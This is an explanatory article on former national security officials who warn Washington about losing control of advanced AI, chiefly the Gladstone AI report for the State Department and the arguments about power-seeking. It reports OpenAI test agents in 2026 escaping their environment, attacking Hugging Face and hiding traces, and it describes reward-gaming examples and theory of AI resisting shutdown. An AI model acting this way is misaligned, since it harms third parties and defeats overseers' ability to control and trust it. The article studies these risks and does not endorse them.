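# National security veterans as messengers of AI loss-of-control warnings in Washington

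## Who are the national security messengers, and what are they warning about?

Since 2021, a small number of former defense, intelligence and diplomatic officials, along with a few security-focused firms and think tanks, have warned Congress and federal agencies that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. Computer scientists and philosophers had already been giving that warning for years. The newcomers added a record of government service, which gave them a chance of reaching officials who had little time for the earlier advocates. But getting a meeting is only weak evidence of changing an official's mind, which is in turn only weak evidence of changing policy.

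Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot regain it. An episode between May and July 2026 illustrates the risk. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of the environment in which OpenAI was testing them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, mounted a multi-day cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face, and tried to erase the traces before OpenAI's engineers could find them. One of the messengers, Brad Carson, is a former Under Secretary of the Army who now runs an advocacy group. He recounts the episode in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026) and argues that companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents.

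### Loss of control and its neighbors

Whether OpenAI's runaway agents count as loss of control depends on the definition. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, defines it as a future system becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact." The OpenAI agents fell far short of that. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition that includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators," which these agents plainly did.

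Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared such definitions for the AI safety organization Apollo Research and found no agreement even on whether recovery has to be impossible. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The 2026 breakout is probably near the bottom of that scale, while Gladstone's definition is near the top. Some writers also count a gradual handover of decisions to AI, even if no AI ever escapes, but Stix and colleagues leave that out of their scale because they consider it too uncertain.

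Gladstone's version depends on a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Harris and colleagues define as a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains. The leading companies say they are trying to build one.

Weaponization, or misuse, is a different danger, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In March 2024, TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* quoted Gladstone's examples of biological, chemical and cyber attacks and new uses of robot swarms. Misuse involves an enemy with intentions, which security agencies exist to deal with. In a loss-of-control scenario, the threat is the system itself, and an American company may well have built it. The two dangers can overlap, for example if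 thieves steal a model from its American developer and turn it against the United States. Harris and colleagues argue that the spread of advanced AI makes both risks worse.

Defense officials also have older meanings for the phrase "loss of control." Stix and colleagues found it used in Pentagon documents for an adversary taking over a weapon, compromised information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) lists losing human control among the risks of military competition in AI, alongside faster warfare and rivals who cut corners on testing. These are serious problems, but a targeting system can misfire and kill a great many people without resisting attempts to switch it off. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, discusses the principle that only human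 leaders should authorize a nuclear launch. This too is a separate issue, because governments would have to decide which decisions to give to machines even if every machine did exactly what its designers wanted.

The fear of falling behind China often conflicts with the fear of losing control of AI, because the first pushes a government to speed up and the second gives it a reason to slow down. The same general's statement to a Senate forum two years earlier, *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (Shanahan, 2023), shows that a security professional can worry about AI safety without discussing loss of control in Gladstone's sense, where AI escapes its makers. He warned of a "race to the bottom" in which the United States and China rush untested systems into service, and he asked for rigorous testing and for talks with Beijing. But his main request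 was for faster military adoption, and he concluded that the country "cannot afford to slow down." The two fears can also appear in the same political platform. Carson told Roll Call in *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) that he would back candidates who oppose selling the best American chips to China and who also want "reasonable guardrails" on AI.

### The argument before 2021

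The security world had already written about losing control of technology. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, put "loss of control" in the subtitle of *Technology Roulette*, his 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that the United States seeks military superiority partly to deter attacks, but that deterrence does not prevent accidents. He expected accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage because new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex, opaque and prone to interact. Rivals then copy them with smaller safety budgets, which creates more ways for things to go wrong. Danzig predicted that on a number of occasions the national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates." He thought that keeping a human "in the loop" offered little protection, and less as time went on. He wanted the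 military to plan for failures, design systems that recover from them, and work with its opponents on shared controls and reporting.

Danzig had an audience of insiders. CNAS (2018) advertised a launch event with a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. But his argument does not require a machine with goals of its own, and would also apply to a sufficiently complicated radar network.

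Three groups from outside the security establishment wrote jointly to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, two years after Congress created it. They were the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Their letter, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), quoted Danzig and urged the commissioners to weigh accidents and unintended escalation against the pursuit of advantage. It devoted only part of one sentence to misalignment, naming "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as one way AI could fail inside a power grid or a nuclear command system. Its other concerns ranged from pandemics to climate change.

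The Commission's final report, in March 2021, moved only slightly toward them. Its main concern was competition with China. On control in Danzig's sense, it recommended better testing, so that commanders could have justified confidence in their systems, and a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The possibility that a general-purpose model might escape its own developers' control was at most a side issue. Danzig, who had the credentials the three organizations lacked, did not make their claim about misaligned machines.

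### Why the messenger came to matter

Much of the money behind that claim came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded to do the most good possible using evidence and reason. By early 2024, the association had become a liability in Washington. VentureBeat reported at the time on a network of EA ties to AI companies, think tanks and congressional staff, and cited an anonymous biosecurity researcher who had called EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration." Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest benefactors, had added to the problem when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

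"Doomer" became the other label for dismissing the warnings. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the network he was attacking, replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. In April 2026, after Sacks had left the job, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane had blamed "doomer" rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail thrown at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

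Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, tried to distance his firm from effective altruism. He told VentureBeat that people charged with protecting American interests had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles," and stressed that the firm had taken no philanthropic money. When Gladstone's report came out two months later, VentureBeat found that critics still linked it to effective altruism. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Beall's co-author Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer," a thought experiment about an AI that ruins the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, "a very deep and interesting question." He had written this on LessWrong, an online forum where people had argued about AI catastrophe for years.

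Party loyalists can also look like insiders, even without Pentagon service. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* described Humans First, a campaign with origins linked to effective altruism, which sought out such loyalists at a time when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new AI models before release.

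### The messengers and their records

Gladstone AI was a government contractor, a four-person company that ran technical briefings on AI for officials. The State Department paid $250,000 for its report. Only one of the three authors had a security career. Edouard Harris, the lead author, and his brother Jeremie had earlier run an AI start-up that went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator. Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris* describes him as a physicist who published on quantum mechanics, started a mentoring marketplace for AI workers and has briefed cabinet members and security officials in three countries.

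Beall is the former Defense Department official of the three. ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, a profile from his Pentagon years, lists him as chief of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Defense Department set up to bring AI into the armed forces. Before that he was a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and he had also worked in the Pentagon's policy office on the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defense and counterterrorism. Press accounts tend to overstate his role slightly. VentureBeat, for example, called him the former head of AI policy for the whole department. He has also worked for Amazon Web Services, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*.

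By the time the State Department report appeared, Beall had left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety. This put him in a second category of messengers, former officials who lead advocacy groups. He now directs the AI Policy Network's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Mark Beall, Jr*. The network's lobbying filings, as summarized by Congress.wiki, mention extreme risks to public safety from "uncontrolled superintelligence." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

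Carson belongs in the same category and held much higher office. The U.S. Army biography lists him as its 31st Under Secretary and 20th General Counsel. He served in Iraq in 2009 and 2010 as a Navy intelligence officer with a bomb-disposal battalion and received the Bronze Star. His group's own profile, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brad Carson*, also lists two terms in Congress as a Democrat from Oklahoma and a period from 2015 as acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness. None of these jobs was about AI, but they gave him seniority and knowledge of how the Pentagon and Congress work. He co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation while president of the University of Tulsa and left the university in May 2025 to run it full time. Loss of control is one of several concerns, along with harm to children and students' over-reliance on chatbots. He told Roll Call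 that such near-term harms weaken the institutions that would have to cope with misaligned AI.

Some national security veterans have also endorsed warnings written by others. Jack Shanahan left the Air Force in 2020 as a lieutenant general after 36 years. According to CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, he was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder program for using AI, and then the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the full endorsement, published in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Shanahan is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction," but allows that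 this may be a failure of his imagination and asks for serious consideration of the book's proposals. Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, went much further, calling the case for "global human annihilation" compelling.

MIRI reported that some of its contacts in Washington were surprised that Shanahan had endorsed the book at all. Many serving officials and congressional staff who saw the manuscript had declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private. Their reluctance makes even a hedged endorsement from a three-star general useful to advocates, though they would be wrong to count him as a believer.

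The Institute for Security and Technology is a nonprofit think tank staffed by practitioners. It brings together technologists, policymakers and industry leaders, and has worked with AI researchers since 2017. According to its paper *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*, the institute began with AI on the battlefield, then drafted recommendations for the State Department on AI in nuclear command systems, and later broadened its work to general-purpose AI. In 2026 it surveyed 111 national security practitioners about the risk. The circle of messengers is small. Shanahan sits on the executive committee of the institute's project on AI and nuclear command, and the institute's website has a profile of Beall.

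### Ways into government

One of several routes these messengers have used is the commissioned study, in which an agency advertises for a contractor and pays for a report. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that this is standard practice when the government "lacks the internal capacity to fully understand" a fast-moving technology. Paying for a report does not mean the agency agrees with it, and the first page of Gladstone's report attributes its views to the authors alone.

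Briefings cost less and are much harder to trace. Carson told Roll Call that members of Congress are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues," so he treats their staff as a very important audience. An aide who attends a good briefing may shape a bill months later with no public sign of where the idea came from.

Testimony leaves a better record, because a committee invites a witness to submit a written statement and answer members' questions in public, as Beall has done. Shanahan submitted his 2023 statement to something similar to a hearing, a forum on AI and national security that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with three colleagues.

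The remaining route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Because it nearly always passes, members of Congress try to attach measures that would stall on their own. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters of a federal override of state AI laws tried to add it to the defense bill in 2025, after it had failed that June. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees draft the bill, and they are the committees a former Pentagon official is most likely to know.

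## How did the State Department come to commission a report on losing control of AI?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI start-up in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model. They became convinced that models would keep getting more capable as they grew larger and that, as Jeremie told VentureBeat, "things were about to get wild." After checking the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other laboratories, they decided to leave their company. They spent the next year studying AI safety and briefing senior defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. By late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they were teaching American officials about language models and the risks of weaponization and loss of control.

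The brothers told TIME that officials at many of the earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. Officials could easily agree with a warning that someone else had to act on. Jeremie gave VentureBeat a similar account, saying that before ChatGPT, "basically any policymaker" would take the warnings seriously if someone explained them clearly, but policymakers did not know what to do about them.

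Almost everything known about these briefings comes from the brothers themselves, whose business was briefing governments. In *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 GZERO Media interview, Jeremie said their audience ranged "from cabinet secretaries to working-level action officers," but named no one. Company records do support the timing. According to HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, the founders set up a Virginia company on October 7, 2021, and registered it to seek federal work eight days later. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai* lists a second company, formed in Delaware in August 2022. The two formation dates may be why press accounts disagree about whether the firm began in 2021 or 2022.

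### The nonproliferation bureau

In late 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted the problem as its own, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. According to TIME, teams there work across agencies on the risks of emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The bureau also had a source of money, its Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund. A later State Department call for proposals, *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, describes the fund's projects as addressing "critical gaps that no other USG entity can fulfill." The fund suited the Harrises because other offices had been telling them that AI risk was not their job.

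AI also resembles the bureau's usual subjects in some ways. Nonproliferation officials are used to technologies that have peaceful uses, could kill huge numbers of people, and depend on materials or equipment that governments can track. Advanced AI depends on specialized chips, which a government can try to control much as it controls uranium enrichment equipment.

The comparison works better for weaponization than for loss of control, where the dangerous system may never leave an American company's computers. The bureau could study that danger and raise it with other governments, but the State Department does not regulate American AI companies, so most of the remedies would have to come from Congress or other agencies.

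### The competition and the contract

Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall briefed the bureau on behalf of Gladstone. On October 26, 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau's fund announced an open competition for a study of advanced AI. HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) reproduces the notice. The department offered a single award of up to $250,000 for a "comprehensive assessment" of proliferation and security risks, particularly those that arise during development. It wanted applicants to cover intentional and accidental harms, "including misalignment."

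That phrase is the best evidence that someone in the bureau had taken the loss-of-control argument seriously. A nonproliferation office would more typically have issued a notice about theft and weapons alone. It is hard to say how much Gladstone influenced this, since officials could have read about misalignment elsewhere, but the briefings came first and covered the same subject.

American companies, universities and nonprofits had until November 28 to apply, and Gladstone won. The firm had helped interest the bureau in the question before it applied. This is fairly common in government consulting, but Gladstone probably knew better than its rivals what the bureau wanted.

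TIME, citing public records, dates the $250,000 contract to November 2022. The work probably began a little later. HigherGov lists an award to Gladstone's Virginia company on January 11, 2023, though it does not identify the project. Harris and colleagues write that they developed their plan over thirteen months, which would put the start in late January 2023, counting back from the delivery date. The department had advertised a cooperative agreement, a form of funding in which the agency normally stays involved in the project, rather than an ordinary purchase.

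The bureau could learn Gladstone's views before the project ended. The final report cites a 2023 survey of AI technologies, labeled "Deliverable 2," which already had a section on risks. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11.

### What the bureau did next

According to TIME, the report was meant to help the bureau decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. TIME asked the State Department what it had decided and got no reply.

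The bureau's later spending plans partly explain why the department commissioned the report. On April 1, 2024, three weeks after Gladstone published it, the fund offered $2 million for work on the security of AI developers, according to HigherGov. The department wanted experts to agree on ways to prevent the loss, theft or leakage of AI systems, and then to test those methods at a developer outside the United States. It justified the project by citing the danger that AI could help malicious actors obtain weapons of mass destruction.

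Later that year the fund offered another $4 million through a U.S. Department of State call, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, with a November 2024 deadline. The call concerned AI that designs drugs and could also identify chemicals as potent as nerve agents. The department issued a call under the same title in 2026, again for $4 million. By then the fund belonged to a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

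The fund treats AI as part of its job and has offered far more for this work than it did for Gladstone's study. But the stated objectives of both 2024 calls concern people stealing or misusing AI, and they omit misalignment, which the fund asked about in 2022. On this evidence, Gladstone's warning about misuse, which fitted the bureau's existing mission, held the bureau's attention longer than its warning about misalignment, which did not fit.

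Gladstone may have had little influence even on that half. Harris and colleagues had warned about the theft of American models, and the bureau had been receiving their work since 2023, so they plausibly had some influence on the April call. But the department had other advisers. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, had asked the International Security Advisory Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of State, for its own report on AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board's findings fall into seven categories, including nuclear proliferation, biological and chemical threats, and autonomous weapons. None is specifically about losing control of general-purpose AI.

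### A client, but not an endorsement

Having the State Department as a client helped Gladstone reach people. Harris and colleagues say they consulted more than two hundred people from three governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told CNN that his team had an "unprecedented level of access" to officials in the public and private sectors. He told GZERO Media that the team also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government looked for weaknesses in the analysis and recommendations. This account of the workshops comes from Gladstone itself, and even if it is accurate, the experts who attended may not have supported the recommendations.

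According to the disclaimer on its first page, Gladstone produced the report "for review" by the State Department, and the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. The department did not respond to several requests for comment from TIME before publication. An official later confirmed that the department had commissioned the study and stressed that it did not represent the government's views, Egan reported for CNN in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. In her quoted remarks, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson praised President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation, but did not address Gladstone's proposals.

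News coverage made it easy to mistake the report's views for the State Department's. TIME's headline said the United States must act to avert an "extinction-level" threat and attributed this to a "government-commissioned report." CNN's headline used the same phrase and credited a "State Dept.-commissioned report." Both descriptions are correct, but neither headline names Gladstone, and a hurried reader could conclude that the department itself was predicting human extinction. CNN mentioned the department's disavowal in its fourth paragraph, and TIME mentioned the disclaimer in its fifth. VentureBeat's article on the report and GZERO Media's interview left it out.

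Gladstone's announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, describes "a first-of-its-kind, government-wide Action Plan." The plan was government-wide in that it proposed tasks for many agencies, but none of them had adopted it.

Hostile readers could also confuse the source. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* quotes William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, who attributed to TIME the claim that open-source AI "will cause" an extinction-level event and called it "very silly." TIME was reporting the view of a contractor, who had described extinction as a worst case. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment but pointed to a social media post that VentureBeat interpreted as criticizing Gladstone's survey methods.

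The State Department's commission clearly got Gladstone attention inside the government and in the press. Without the department's name, a long policy report by a four-person company would probably have attracted much less.

### Briefings after publication

Gladstone planned to use that attention to brief policymakers on action by Congress and the executive branch, which Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat would be the firm's "next big push." He said the work had become harder since ChatGPT's release because technology companies were now lobbying for light regulation while others demanded an unrealistic halt to AI progress, leaving less room for proposals like his.

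Procurement records show that the firm kept some government business. HigherGov lists an award to Gladstone's Delaware company on February 14, 2024, less than two weeks before the firm delivered the report. Starbridge, a database for companies that sell to governments, lists a Defense Department order on June 20, 2025. Neither entry describes the work or identifies any official who heard Gladstone's case for its plan. The orders may well have been for courses, since the Delaware company's main registered line of business is computer training.

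### Americans for AI Safety

Beall launched Americans for AI Safety, which he believed was the first super PAC devoted to the subject, on the day the report came out. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its election spending with them. Beall founded the group with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and stressed that it was bipartisan.

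VentureBeat thought it strange to launch a super PAC on the same day as an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris said that the super PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no part in the timing. Beall connected the two more readily. He said Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper," but "now, the real work begins," meaning getting a first law through Congress. The timing gave critics a reason to see the study as the opening of a campaign, though it did not make the report's analysis any worse.

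The super PAC told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and to see legislation pass by the end of that year. Beall said he had secured initial money and planned to raise millions of dollars within weeks or months, but the group did not disclose any funding commitments.

The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025), which ranks super PACs by their independent spending on the 2024 campaign, does not list Americans for AI Safety among the committees that spent more than about $256,000. The ranking covers only money spent directly on supporting or opposing candidates, so it does not show how much the group raised or whether it paid for other activities, such as the voter education that Beall had promised. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million over the same two-year election cycle. Congress did not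 pass the AI safety law that Beall wanted by the end of 2024.

Both founders stayed in the field. Beall went on to the AI Policy Network, and Steinhauser became chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. That nonprofit launched in June 2025 to educate the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. Others eventually raised money on the scale Beall had hoped for. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan nonprofit with ties to three political committees, one for each party and one for both. Its first $20 million from Anthropic, an AI company, was probably many times what Americans for AI Safety ever had.

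## What did the Gladstone report argue, and does the argument hold?

Gladstone's case for government action goes roughly as follows. The leading AI companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed within a few years. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals would tend to gather power and resist correction. Competition discourages the companies from slowing down to solve this problem, so the government has to step in.

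The Gladstone report makes a reasonable case for precautions, because the worst outcome is extinction and nobody has shown that the chance of it is tiny, but a weaker case for expecting that outcome. TIME quoted the full report as warning that advanced systems "could behave adversarially to human beings by default." The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because power is useful for almost any goal, an AI would take enough of it to disempower humanity.

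### Why Gladstone expected misaligned AGI

Gladstone set out its reasoning most fully in a background study it gave the State Department in November 2023, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). The study started from the trend that had alarmed the Harris brothers in 2020. Developers were using about four times as much computation each year to train their leading models, and the larger models were consistently more capable. Executives and researchers at the top companies thought AGI plausible within five years. According to the study, within three years AI systems would very likely show at least some of a list of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents.

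This part has aged well, as OpenAI's runaway agents showed in 2026, although they did not cause a catastrophe.

The claim about alignment combines two problems. The first, outer alignment, is choosing a training objective that is safe for a very capable system to pursue. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable stand-in, and the system may find a way to score well without doing what they intended. In one OpenAI experiment, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle the wrong way and smash into walls because this earned more points than racing. In another, human evaluators scored a simulated robot arm on how well it grabbed a ball, and the arm learned to put its hand between the ball and the evaluator's viewpoint so that it only appeared to grab the ball.

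Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to adopt the objective its developers chose. Researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game, always placing the coin in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to reach the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. Harris and colleagues conclude that developers can neither specify safe goals nor reliably convey them to powerful systems.

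Gladstone's electric grid examples show how loss of control differs from misuse. ABC 17 News quoted the action plan's scenario of a person ordering an AI to "Execute an untraceable cyberattack to crash the North American electric grid." In the background study's scenario, an operator who intends no attack asks an AI to minimize the gap between electricity supply and demand, and the AI causes a disaster that reduces demand to zero.

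Philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems will often be somewhat misaligned, but points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned. Gladstone's conclusion requires a system that cares so little about disempowering people that it would do so to achieve some other goal. The known examples of misalignment are much milder and often involve very simple programs. Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

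That reply is weak evidence about how an AI agent would behave. The inner alignment worry is that a system may understand what people want and still pursue something else. OpenAI's runaway agents could presumably have explained why hacking another company was wrong. But Thorstad is right that a boat going in circles is very different from a machine that overthrows its makers, and the Gladstone report relies mostly on extrapolation to connect the two.

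### The power-seeking theorem

Gladstone argues that misaligned systems would seek power even without human ambitions. A system can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and it is less likely to achieve its current goal if people give it a different one. Extra resources usually help it succeed. These points apply to almost any goal, so researchers expect sufficiently advanced systems to resist shutdown, gather resources and resist correction.

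For mathematical support, the opening sentence of Gladstone's plan cites Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, after discounting. Turner and colleagues then define the power of a state s as

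POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot affect. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

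Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in that state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. Now suppose the agent is in a room with two states and can stay in either or move between them. It can settle in the better one, and the average of the larger of two random numbers is 2/3, so the agent has more power in the room than when it is shut down.

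The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, and the proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the off state's reward with some other state's produces a reward function that makes staying on the best choice. For example, suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can settle in any of ten places, one of which is the off state. If the ten places have different rewards, shutdown is best in only one-tenth of the ways to arrange those rewards. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even those that look nothing like the game's real score.

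This is a real result, but it falls well short of Gladstone's conclusion. It covers perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe, while real AI systems are rarely optimal. Later work has partly addressed this limitation. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-making that are not optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the work in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training. But it is still unclear whether today's most capable systems treat shutdown as something to avoid, and Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not simply optimize reward.

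The theorem's result about "most reward functions" also may not hold for most AI systems people will build, because it counts every arrangement of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function." *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) concludes that a result that ignores designers' choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Gladstone could fairly reply that good judgment is not enough, because developers cannot reliably get their intended goals into the system. But the theorem would then support the danger only if that claim about alignment is true, so it is not independent evidence.

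Thorstad illustrates the problem with counting states by imagining "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If designers replaced the off state with a big enough Dreamland, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favor going there, and the danger would be easy to fix. But if a clever agent would see that those states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

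The largest gap in the argument is the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and write that "We do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" they would disempower others. Thorstad compares such resources to money, which is useful for nearly everything people want, although few people would rob a bank to get it. No theorem proves the much stronger claim in Gladstone's background study that a system which prevents its own shutdown, resists correction and gathers resources without limit "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction" if left to operate.

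The informal argument holds without the theorem. A system working toward a goal over a long period has a reason to avoid interruption, unless its training gives it a stronger reason to accept interruption. Experiments are needed to show how strongly real systems act on that reason. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done from the engineers, which shows that evasion can happen in practice, but not that the agents wanted power over people.

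### What the interviews add

Gladstone's most original evidence came from conversations with more than two hundred people, including staff at the leading AI companies. This evidence mainly concerns the claim about competition. Gladstone argued that the first company to build AGI would probably collect most of the profits, so each company has a strong reason to hurry and little immediate reason to spend money on safety. According to TIME, the conversations suggest that many safety workers worried about how such incentives affected their executives' decisions.

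Employees know things that outsiders do not, such as how their company tests unreleased models and whether anyone monitors the tests. They risk their careers by speaking openly, so Gladstone had a good reason to keep them anonymous. But readers cannot tell how senior an anonymous source is, what question Gladstone asked, or whether other employees disagreed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and already shared most of Gladstone's concerns, criticized this evidence soon after publication. He noted that the report supported its account of unprepared laboratories with worrying remarks from about three of the roughly 200 people Gladstone spoke to. If the rest thought things were fine, the remarks would not be very alarming. He wanted to know what share of the people Gladstone asked thought their company was unprepared. Asking everyone the same question and publishing the totals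 would have protected the sources just as well and told readers much more.

Mowshowitz thought that the report would therefore fail to convince an informed skeptic. It repeated a familiar argument about loss of control, and a skeptic could answer its citations of worried experts by citing others who were not worried. He did think it could help newcomers who would take the subject more seriously in a government-commissioned report. Many of Gladstone's intended readers fit that description, but their willingness to consider the argument doesn't show that it is sound. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) describes a similar split, with many critics dismissing the report for lack of evidence while others praised its practical proposals.

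Gladstone's partial answer is that waiting for proof could be fatal. Harris and colleagues describe the risks as severe, uncertain and irreversible, and conclude that a plan needs "a wide margin of safety." This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it does not determine how wide the margin should be, and a wider margin means restricting a greater share of useful AI.

Mowshowitz also objected that the report considers loss of control only as a result of alignment failure. People could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Companies that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that did not, until humans had little say over the economy. Some people might also give an AI power deliberately, or set it free.

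This is a fair criticism of the action plan, but Gladstone's background study does warn that companies may hand strategy and management to AI because it is more profitable, which could lead to humans losing control of the economy and society. Harris and colleagues considered the timing and likelihood unclear and gave priority to weaponization and alignment failure. That choice affected the remedies, because requiring a license to train dangerous models would do little to stop thousands of firms from gradually delegating decisions to safe ones.

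### The five lines of effort

The plan takes its title, *Defense in Depth*, from the practice of overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is disastrous. Harris and colleagues divide it into five "lines of effort." In general, the executive branch would act quickly to gain time, Congress would then write permanent rules, and diplomats would extend them abroad.

The Gladstone report first proposes interim safeguards for the next one to three years. An AI Observatory would track advanced AI for the government, a task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers, and new controls would cover the supply of chips and other inputs. TIME reported that Gladstone wanted officials to explore granting chip export licenses only if the chips contained technology that could detect their use in large training runs.

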